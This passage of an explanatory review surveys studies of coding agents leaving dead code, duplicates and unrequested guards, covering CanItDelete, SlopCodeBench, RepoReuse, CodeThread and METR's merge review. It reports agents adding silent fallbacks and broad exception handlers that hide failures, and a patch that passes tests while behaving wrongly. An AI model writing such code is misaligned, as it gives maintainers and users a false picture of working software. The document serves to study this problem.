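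The blog post reports a developer's impression, and the evidence for it is indirect. In the experiment with issues that no longer needed fixing, Sonnet 4.6 checked the project's version history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone, but in only 31.4% of the others. When the researchers deleted the history and also left the agent to set up its own test environment, the agent correctly left the code alone in 50.0% of runs, down from 65.0%. Because they made both changes together, it isn't clear how much of that drop came from the missing history.

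Missing information may make leftover code more common, but giving agents the relevant facts might not be enough to prevent it. In the ParanoiaEval tasks, models often guarded against a failure even when they had evidence that it could not happen.

In *Go forth and `git rm -f`* (Massey), Claude Opus 4.7 lists reasons why models avoid deleting code, including the rewards used in training and the risk that code that looks dead still runs through a configuration file. That risk is real in some projects. But a model can't look up how its developer trained it, so its answer is another conjecture and may only repeat what people have written about the problem.

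### CanItDelete: tasks that only require deletion

In ordinary repairs, it is hard to tell why a model left old code in place. It may not have found the code, may not have recognized that the code should be deleted, or may have failed to delete it because it also had to write the replacement. To separate these possibilities, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the only correct change is to delete code.

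The researchers started with the 100 most-starred active GitHub repositories in each of Python and JavaScript. They found 79,074 edits in which a developer had deleted lines from a file and added none. They ranked the edits by file length, number of deleted lines and number of separate places where lines were deleted, all weighted equally. The benchmark consists of the 200 highest-ranked edits, with no more than one file from any commit. In the typical task, the model has to remove 34 lines from four places in a file of about 1,550 lines.

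The model gets the whole file and a short request, typically eight words long. A program then checks that all of the unwanted code is gone and that the rest of the file works as before. Commenting code out doesn't count as deleting it. If the same line occurs several times, the model has to delete the right copies.

Of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79.0% of the tasks correct, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. Four models scored between 65% and 67%, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, scored 18.0%. There were nineteen tasks that no model solved. In 69.8% of all failures, the model left some of the code it should have removed. Although the tasks required only deletion, the models added new code and kept the old in between 12% and 35% of their individual failures, much like the Guard-and-Go patches in real repairs.

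Stronger models left fewer required deletions unfinished but more often made other invalid changes. GPT-4.1 left required deletions unfinished in 114 of the 200 tasks, compared with 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed all of the unwanted code and then made some other invalid change in 32 tasks, compared with 14 for GPT-4.1. Most of these changes by GPT-5.6 Sol were over-deletion, which means it also removed code that should have stayed.

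The researchers then gave five of the models more help in three steps, each time keeping the help from the step before:

1. The first prompt contained only the short request.
2. The second also demanded complete removal and forbade guards, fallbacks, disabled branches, replacement code and other workarounds.
3. The third also named the functions or regions that contained the unwanted code.
4. The fourth also marked the exact lines to delete and told the model to keep everything else.

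| Model | Request only | With explicit instruction | With regions named | With exact lines | Code still left, with exact lines | Other invalid change, with exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
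| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% |

The first four numeric columns show success rates. The rates for Opus 4.8 cover the 173 tasks for which it returned usable answers to all four prompts.

The explicit instruction raised or lowered the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Misunderstanding the request was therefore not the main problem. But even the short request was for a removal, so this result doesn't show how much an explicit instruction would affect success when a user asks for a new feature and doesn't mention the old code.

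Naming the regions raised success by up to 7 points. Marking the exact lines raised it by 6.5 to 31.5 points over the short request. The models could evidently tell that the task called for a deletion and could often locate the rough area, but they could not identify exactly which lines to delete. This fits the idea that missing information about the code matters more than a bias against deleting, at least when the user has asked for a deletion.

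Knowing what to remove and stopping at the right place seem to be separate skills. When given the exact lines to remove, GPT-5.6 Sol left unwanted code behind in only 6 tasks, down from 20. But in 33 tasks it removed all of the unwanted code and also changed something else, about as many as with the short request (32). For Qwen3-235B, this second kind of failure rose from 41 tasks to 52 as unfinished deletions became rarer.

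The success rates don't predict how often an agent will fail at an ordinary cleanup, because the researchers chose the hardest edits. The files come from popular projects, so the finished versions may have been in some models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the requests, which could have given it an advantage. The results don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1-sol. The progress from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that newer models will leave less code behind, but not that they will over-delete less.

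### Teaching a small model to delete

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that models get too little practice at deletion in post-training. In their explanation, which combines several of the others, models learn from text to prefer adding and learn from their training tasks to act, and the rewards correct neither tendency. To test whether practice would help, the researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

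Both versions were trained on the same 15.9 billion tokens of code data. One was also trained on 12,821 examples of deletion, which made up about 0.7% of its training tokens. Of these, 10,000 were single-file edits and 2,821 were changes across a repository. Other models wrote the solutions, and automatic checks rejected the ones that failed. The examples included none of the CanItDelete tasks.

| Result | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
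|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: success | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: over-deletion | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified: success | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit: success | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EditBench: success | 39.3% | 39.1% |

The model with the deletion examples left unwanted code behind less often, but only about half of that improvement produced correct edits. In the other half, the model removed the unwanted code but also made an invalid change, usually deleting too much. It also solved more real issues in SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes involve some deletion. Its results barely changed on CanItEdit and EditBench, two benchmarks of general editing instructions.

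The pilot shows that a small amount of training data can change how a model deletes code. It doesn't show that a lack of such data causes the problem in leading models, which are far larger and have had different training. Even with the extra examples, this model failed 86.3% of the CanItDelete tasks, while the best of the twelve other models failed 21%.

The gain on SWE-bench Verified could also have come from learning to repair software in general, since the 2,821 repository examples showed an agent finding code, editing it and passing tests. Training a third version on the same number of repairs without deletions would help to settle this. The researchers ran each benchmark three times but trained each version only once, so some of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

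## Measuring how leftover code builds up over many changes

Researchers can judge a single patch by comparing it with a developer's patch for the same issue. They can't do this for a codebase that agents have changed fifty times, because nobody has written the same software by hand. Instead, they count signs of excess in the code, such as copied lines, very complicated functions and handlers that catch every error. These signs are easy to count, but they reveal only part of the leftover code.

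### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier code. SWE-bench Verified doesn't test this, because each of its tasks starts from code that people wrote. SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, and 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation.

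In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or text patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic into every function at the start will have to restructure the program later or work around what it wrote.

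The specifications describe only what goes into the program and what should come out, so the agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests or their results. The standard prompt tells it to implement a program that fully meets the specification and adds that this is all it needs to do. The main results therefore show what agents do when nobody asks for clean code. (Prompts that did ask for it lowered both of the scores below, but mostly didn't stop them from rising.)

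### Verbosity and erosion

The first score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ cloned lines| / |all lines|

A flagged line matches one of 137 patterns that the researchers wrote for wasteful code, such as a needless check for an empty list. A cloned line belongs to a block with the same structure as another block in the program. The symbol ∪ means that a line that is both flagged and cloned counts once. If a program has 200 lines, of which 50 are flagged, 30 are cloned and 10 are both, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200, or 0.35.

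The second score, erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is normally one plus the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. The original `product_name` has a complexity of 1, and the agent's version, which adds an `if`, has 2.

Each function *f* gets a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its source lines of code (SLOC):

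mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each. Only the large function is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/240, or 0.83. Splitting the large function into three with complexities of 7 or 8 would reduce erosion to zero, although the program would still contain the same branches.

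Neither score was designed to find leftover code. No function in the agent's `get_price` patch comes near a complexity of 10, so the patch has zero erosion, like the developer's version. Erosion rises only when many leftover branches accumulate in one function. Dead code can even lower it. If the program above gained an unused function with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, its erosion would fall to 200/260, or 0.77. Verbosity would not count that function either, unless it duplicated other code or matched one of the patterns.

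### What happened as the programs grew

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Most of the code the researchers measured therefore failed at least one test, unlike the passing patches in the studies of SWE-bench Verified.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is natural because the later programs do more. But erosion is a share of the total, so it would have stayed level if the agents had put new features into small functions as often as into large ones.

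In Claude Opus 4.7's program for the forge problem, for example, the `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the formula above, its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but by the last checkpoint the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop. The loop had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, although one small helper function could have handled all seven.

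Verbosity grew because the agents duplicated more code. The share of duplicated code rose by 96% over the runs, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%. The agents wrote wasteful lines at a steady rate from the start, but copied more as there was more code to copy.

Orlanski's blog post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* traces one of these copies in an earlier version of the benchmark. At the third checkpoint of a circuit simulator, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function to read numbers such as `0b101`. The fourth checkpoint required a third value, X, for signals that are neither 0 nor 1. The agent copied the function, changed the copy to allow X, and kept both versions. Adding a parameter to the original would have been enough. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had added more than 4,500 lines without merging or changing either function. It had also copied most of the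 150-line class that evaluates a circuit. Both number-reading functions were in use, so a search for dead code would have missed the copy.

### How human projects compare

For comparison, Orlanski's group measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| Code measured | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' programs, average over 2,869 checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |
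| Human repositories, average of latest versions | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Verbosity and erosion varied little with a repository's popularity. Repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, and those with at least 10,000 stars averaged 0.19 and 0.37.

The researchers also sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history to see how the scores changed. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories that they could compare and in 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity rose in 68% of human repositories and 75.5% of agents' runs. The difference in speed was bigger. An agent's verbosity rose by an average of 0.0144 per checkpoint, compared with 0.0022 per sampled commit in the median human repository. For erosion, the figures were 0.0264 and 0.0053. These comparisons are rough because a checkpoint and a sampled commit are not the same amount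 of work.

The gap in verbosity probably overstates the difference between agents and people. The researchers based their patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the patterns are likely to match agents' habits better than human ones. Code can also score high without being wasteful. The Transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it repeats much of the same code in separate files for each family of models.

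Measuring erosion doesn't depend on a list of bad habits, but the programs being compared were very different. The agents wrote fairly small command-line tools and web services, where one overgrown `main` function can hold much of the total complexity. The human repositories were maintained projects, some very large, and many probably had reviewers who asked for changes. The comparison shows that unreviewed agent code looks much worse than typical open-source code, but not how a person would have done on the same 36 problems with the same instructions.

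### Scores of newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes models released since the paper. The table compares them with two older models. Effort is the setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Cloned lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | High | 0.76 | 0.48 | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.4% |
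| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 0.66 | 0.38 | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 0.79 | 0.39 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.75 | 0.36 | 20.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 8.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 3.3% |
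| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.32 | 7.9% |

Verbosity has improved a lot. GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort scores 0.16, below the human average of 0.19, and several other new models are close to that average. Erosion has improved much less. Fable 5.1 has the lowest erosion score among the new models, 0.47, which is well above the human average of 0.34 and hardly better than GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Sol does worse than GPT-5.5 at both effort levels. The newest agents evidently write fewer wasteful lines but still put too much of their logic into a few large functions.

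GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had lower erosion and verbosity scores at higher effort settings. GPT-6 Sol's scores barely changed, but its share of cloned lines was far higher at the higher setting. Comparisons between entries are uncertain because the leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each one. Two of its GPT-5.4 entries match the paper's runs in which the model was prompted to plan or to write cleaner code, so some of the newer entries could also have used such prompts. The scores are also averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse as a program grows.

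### Writing a function that already exists

SlopCodeBench detects copies but doesn't show why the agent made them. The agent may not have seen the existing function, or it may have seen it and written another anyway. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases with a benchmark called RepoReuse.

It contains 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries, such as the plotting library seaborn. In each task, the agent has to write three new functions. The reference solution calls existing library functions and, from the second task on, functions from earlier tasks in the chain. As in SlopCodeBench, the agent starts each task in a new session but continues from its own earlier code. The request lists the names and behaviour of the functions the agent wrote earlier and encourages the agent to reuse them. The request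 doesn't name the relevant library functions, so the agent has to find those itself.

The researchers ran four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 tasks. For each function the reference solution used, they recorded whether the agent opened it and whether the agent's code called it. They counted a function as rewritten if the agent's code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions it relies on.

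| Average over all eight combinations | Early in the chain | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant functions of its own that it reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains containing a rewritten function | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The pass rates barely changed over the five tasks, so the tests gave no sign of the duplication.

The agents read much less of the library as they went on, but their reuse of its functions fell by at most 9.2 percentage points from the first task to the fifth, and in one combination it rose slightly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents had seen how to call these functions in their own earlier code.

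Every combination of model and harness opened at least 98.9% of the agent's own relevant functions but called only 67.0% to 86.4% of them, so failure to find the code doesn't explain why the agents reused less of their own work. In the fourth task of one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres values within groups. In the fifth, it read that function in full and then wrote the same logic again. Its solution passed all ten tests but took 262 lines, while the reference solution called the existing function and took 68.

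The figure is cumulative, so it can rise from 13.8% to 50.8% even if the agents don't get worse. Once a chain contains a rewritten function, it stays in the count. If every task had the same independent 13.8% chance of adding a rewritten function, 52% of the chains (1 − 0.862⁵) would have at least one after five tasks, close to the measured 50.8%. The duplicates therefore seem to build up at a steady rate. The differences between models were larger. With the OpenCode harness, 25.3% of DeepSeek-v4.1-flash's chains contained a rewritten function by the end, compared with 69.3% of Qwen3.7-plus's.

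Ma and colleagues then varied what the request told Qwen3.7-plus about its earlier work. The code itself stayed in the repository each time.

| Information in the request | Own functions reused | Chains with a rewritten function by the fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier tasks | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| List of earlier functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Full source code of earlier tasks | 29.2% | 94.7% |

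The full source code was no more useful than no information. This fits the suspicion that agents duplicate code partly because a new session lacks information about what earlier ones did, but it also shows that the form of the information matters. However, only the list came with explicit encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for some of the difference. Without any notes, the agent opened about twice as many files per task as it did with the list, and it reused more of the library (58.9% of the relevant functions, up from 50.5%).

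RepoReuse covers only five libraries, and a model wrote its tasks so that a correct solution would naturally call existing functions. Ordinary work offers fewer chances to reuse code, so the share of tasks with duplicates may well be lower. A solution can also be good without calling the expected function, so the count of rewritten functions is better evidence of waste than the reuse rate alone.

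### AI commits in public repositories

Controlled tests leave out the people who review, fix and rewrite an agent's code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied what remains in real projects. They found 302,579 commits in 6,299 GitHub repositories that listed Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin as the commit's author or co-author. They ran linters (programs that look for suspicious code without running it) and a security scanner on the affected files before and after each commit.

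The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any, and those averaged more than 17 each. Most of the issues (89.3%) were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it.

The most common issue was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. In one case, Claude Code wrote an `except: pass` in the web archiving tool ArchiveBox, so the program continued silently if it couldn't load a file. Somebody fixed it within hours. Unused variables, parameters, arguments and imports accounted for at least another 70,005 issues. Together, these faults make up about 23% of the total and are the closest the study comes to counting fallbacks and dead code. A linter would flag the two `except Exception` lines in `get_price`, but not the unnecessary condition in `product_name`.

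By the time of the study, 22.7% of the issues that the researchers could track were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers and agents remove most of these issues either soon or not at all, although the older and newer commits may differ in other ways. An issue can also disappear because someone rewrote or deleted the surrounding code for another reason.

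The AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. This is the best evidence against the idea that agents steadily make codebases worse, but the difference is only 1.6%, and the counting rules could easily have produced it. If a large insertion pushed an old issue far down the file, the researchers' method could count it as fixed without also counting it as new. On the other hand, they left out commits that only deleted code, where agents would have removed the most. They also didn't run the same analysis on human commits, so we can't tell whether people would have left more or fewer issues behind.

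### GitClear's trends since 2023

GitClear, a company that sells code analytics, reports a more worrying trend. It analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 with the software company GitKraken, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). Three of its measures relate directly to leftover code:

- Error masking rose by 47%. This is the density of constructs that keep an unexpected input from causing an error, such as catch blocks and placeholder functions.
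- Changes that update or remove code untouched for more than a year fell by 74%.
- Duplication, counted as five or more meaningful lines in a row that repeat, rose by 81%.

The first two are especially relevant because they track the habits of hiding failures and leaving old code alone, which complexity scores miss. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, says that maintainers will have to work out which error handling has a purpose and which an AI added as a shortcut. He also finds it encouraging that duplication has recently grown more slowly.

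These trends compare years, so they don't isolate AI as the cause. AI-assisted commits made up only about a quarter of all commits in the study. Suppose edits to old code are measured as a share of all changes, commits are about equal in size, and people's own habits stayed the same. Even if AI-assisted commits had never touched old code, the share would have fallen by only about 25%, far less than the reported 74%. So either AI commits are much larger than others, GitClear missed many of them, or people also changed how they work. A growing number of new projects, which have no old code to edit, would also lower the share. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the subject, because companies worried about code quality are its potential customers.

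### Tracking the build-up in one codebase

A team that uses agents can apply the same measures to its own repository. For each merged change, it can record the share of duplicated lines, the number of functions with a complexity above 10, and the number of exception handlers that catch every error. Radon, a free tool, calculates the complexity of Python functions, and common linters detect these handlers. The trend in each measure is more useful than its value at any one time, because some projects have good reasons for high values.

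Measuring only duplication and complexity would miss most of the examples from the online shop. It helps to also count the lines each change deletes from older code, especially when the change is supposed to replace something. A replacement that adds 200 lines and deletes none is worth checking, even if no score changes. These counts can't show whether a surviving fallback is leftover code, because that depends on what the task required and which failures can happen.

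## Judging what leftover code costs later

Cleaning up an agent's patch takes time and money now, and the benefit comes later. Some developers doubt there will be any benefit once agents do most of the maintenance.

### The argument for leaving it in

In a blog post, Heath summarises the argument for leaving messy code alone. Its proponents say that clean code only ever helped human readers, and that an agent can keep searching a tangled codebase until it finds the lines to change. If people no longer read the code, all that matters is whether it works. Rewriting has also become easy. Karpathy's agent cut 1,000 lines to 100 after one suggestion, so a team could leave a mess alone until it causes trouble.

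Heath, who also offers a course on technical debt (the later cost of shortcuts in code), disagrees. Agents find code mostly by searching for words they expect it to contain, so they need more searches when names are odd. If the same logic appears in several places, an agent may change one copy and miss the others. Irrelevant code also takes up room in the context window, the limited text a model can take in at once, and models tend to do worse as a session gets longer.

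Having an agent clean up the code later also depends on somebody asking for it. *RepoClean* (2026) reports that agents remove much less obsolete code when the request doesn't mention cleanup. It built its 200 tasks by putting code that developers had deleted back into newer versions of 34 Python projects and keeping the cases where this made passing tests fail. These cases show that leftover code can break working features, but not how often it does, because they were selected for test failures.

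### What a messy repository costs an agent

Heath gives reasons but no measurements. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested the effect on six pairs of repositories. The two repositories in a pair behave the same, but one triggers far more warnings from SonarQube, a program that checks code quality. For three pairs, agents made the messy version from clean code by copying logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents made the clean version by cleaning up messy code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the clean version and ten times on the messy one, 660 runs in total.

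The agent passed about as many of the hidden tests on messy code (92.1%) as on clean code (91.3%), but the messy code made the work slightly more expensive. On clean code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The effect on token use depended on the task. The agent read 10.7% fewer tokens in the cleaner version of the code when a change spanned several modules, but 1.8% more when the work centred on one complicated function or class. In one repository, the cleanup had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short, well-named ones, and the agent needed 35% fewer input tokens for a task there. In another, the cleanup had added helper functions around the main logic but left that logic in place, and the agent needed 8% more. Token use varied so much between identical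 runs that the 8% increase could be noise.

Token savings alone will rarely justify a cleanup. If cleaning an area uses as many tokens as one ordinary task, and each later task there uses 7% fewer, the cleanup breaks even after about 14 tasks (1/0.07). Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they had little reason to play down the benefits of clean code. But each run covered a single task, so they could not see whether one agent's mess causes the next agent to fail.

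### CodeThread: building on agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied two successive code changes in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, starts with a task from an existing benchmark. The researchers empty the functions that the task concerns, and an agent rewrites them from a written description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's issue. The same model then fixes that issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the developers' original.

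The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the model started from agent code. It covers the tasks that all four models could be compared on, and the last row pools them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
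| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Three of the models did worse on agent code than on the developers' originals, and GPT-5 did equally well on both. The results for the two small benchmarks mean little, since one task changes the score by 3.1 points in SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.2 in FeatBench. Each model also had only one try per task. The originals are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the agent code look worse by comparison.

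To find out what caused the gap, Patel and colleagues examined the 454 cases across all their runs in which the model succeeded from only one of the two starting points. In 64.3% of these, it succeeded from the developers' code. The researchers then tested which features of the code were associated with that outcome.

The researchers used standard code metrics, two of complexity and two of size, to compare the agent's first patch with the human version. The odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no association. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but they don't support the idea that longer or more complicated code causes problems for the next agent.

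Changes to input checks and error handling did matter. These included an added check that stops a function early, a different exception type, and a silent fallback, such as returning `None` for a missing value where the developers' code raised an error. When the agent's first patch contained such a change, the odds that only the developers' code led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, odds of 3 to 2 (60%) would rise to about 2.7 to 1 (73%).

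This is the most direct evidence that unrequested fallbacks and guards hurt later work, though they explain only part of the gap. A language model judged that the altered behaviour had caused the later failure in 20.6% of the 262 cases it examined. In 74.4%, the failure had some other cause, which the researchers didn't identify. The next agent left the altered behaviour unchanged in 85.9% of the cases.

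### Untidy code or failing tests

An agent's earlier code can hinder later work because it is hard to build on or because it is wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three real changes, taken from 50 Python projects.

An agent made the three changes in order, each in a new session. It attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. The agents never saw the tests that decided whether a change was correct.

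Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier code. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction.

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed the tests for the earlier changes. The middle columns show how often the agent solved the new task and passed all the earlier tests.

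| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The whole disadvantage came from code that was already failing earlier tests. The 1.9% is low partly because success required repairing the old failure as well as completing the new task, but agents starting from failing code also did worse on the new task alone. Where the earlier tests passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers', even after the researchers removed tasks that the earlier work had already solved.

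In one sequence of tasks, Claude Code first had to add a function to the `unidiff` library that reads a patch from a string. It split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. In the next task, the agent read its own function, copied the faulty logic into a second place, and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, it solved the second task.

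Code metrics did no better here than in CodeThread. Pan's group measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size, complexity and how many other parts of the program they affected. None predicted when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers' code.

CodeThread's agents also started from code that passed the earlier tests, yet most of them did worse on it. The two findings are consistent if some of that code behaved differently in ways the earlier tests missed and the later tests caught. A silent fallback is one such difference. The models also differed, and chance could explain part of the disagreement.

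Pan and colleagues advise teams to rerun the tests from earlier tasks after every agent change, and say that reviewing agent code for style or structure doesn't protect later work. Rerunning the tests is sound advice, but their evidence is too limited to support the claim about review, because leftover code has little time to build up over three changes, and the developers' patches had a median length of only 17 lines. In longer tests by Orlanski and colleagues, agents' programs kept getting more convoluted over as many as eight stages. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which also uses longer sequences, reports that agents spent more effort on rework and error recovery as technical debt grew, but its results don't separate the effects of untidy code from those of broken code.

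Tests also miss some of the most serious failures. For example, the agent's `get_price` passes all of the online shop's tests, so it would count as sound in this kind of study.

### Whether projects slow down

Controlled tasks can't show whether a whole project slows down. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the adopters started using it between August 2024 and March 2025. They added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from code analysis rose by 30% and total complexity by about 42%, and both stayed high.

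Much of this increase came from the projects getting bigger. Adjusted for size, complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Increases in complexity also tended to come before drops in output, which suggests that the added complexity slowed developers down. But the researchers estimate that only a roughly threefold increase in complexity would cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers probably became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Lines added is also a poor measure of progress, since it counts leftover code as output.

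*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, a 2026 study of more autonomous tools, found lasting speed gains only in projects that had not used an AI code editor before. Complexity and warnings rose even where the gains were weak.

### What maintainers refused to merge

Leftover code can also cause problems right away, when a reviewer sends the patch back. In the review of 296 agent patches described earlier, METR found that maintainers would merge a model's work at a rate on average 24.2 points below its SWE-bench Verified score. Without the adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, the gap is 34.9 points.

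This gap reflects both faulty patches and messy code. Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR charts these reasons for each model but doesn't give the overall share of refusals due to code quality. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals were for patches that did not work. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), points out that patches rarely broke other code and that judgments of style are partly a matter of opinion.

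METR also deleted stray debugging files from the patches before the review, so the maintainers didn't see all the clutter the agents had left.

The newest model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Later models still fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult work. On the hardest part of a benchmark that Cognition published in June 2026, the best score was only 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). The benchmark measures whether a maintainer would merge the patch, so its scores also don't separate untidy code from code that doesn't work.

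When someone rejects code for poor quality, they are also partly predicting that it will cause trouble later. The results from CodeThread and Pan's group suggest that the code's size and complexity are a weak basis for that prediction, at least when an agent does the later work.

### Choosing how much to clean up

The evidence supports fixing code that behaves wrongly or hides failures before code that only looks bad. How much more cleanup is worthwhile depends on how long the code will last and who will rely on it.

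A throwaway prototype needs almost no cleanup, because dead code and duplicates won't last long enough to matter. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* automatically merges every agent patch in a one-person project and deals with problems as they come up, accepting worse code for speed. That is reasonable as long as the person who makes the choice also has to deal with the resulting problems. If the prototype turns into a product, the team should clean it up or rewrite it before other people depend on it.

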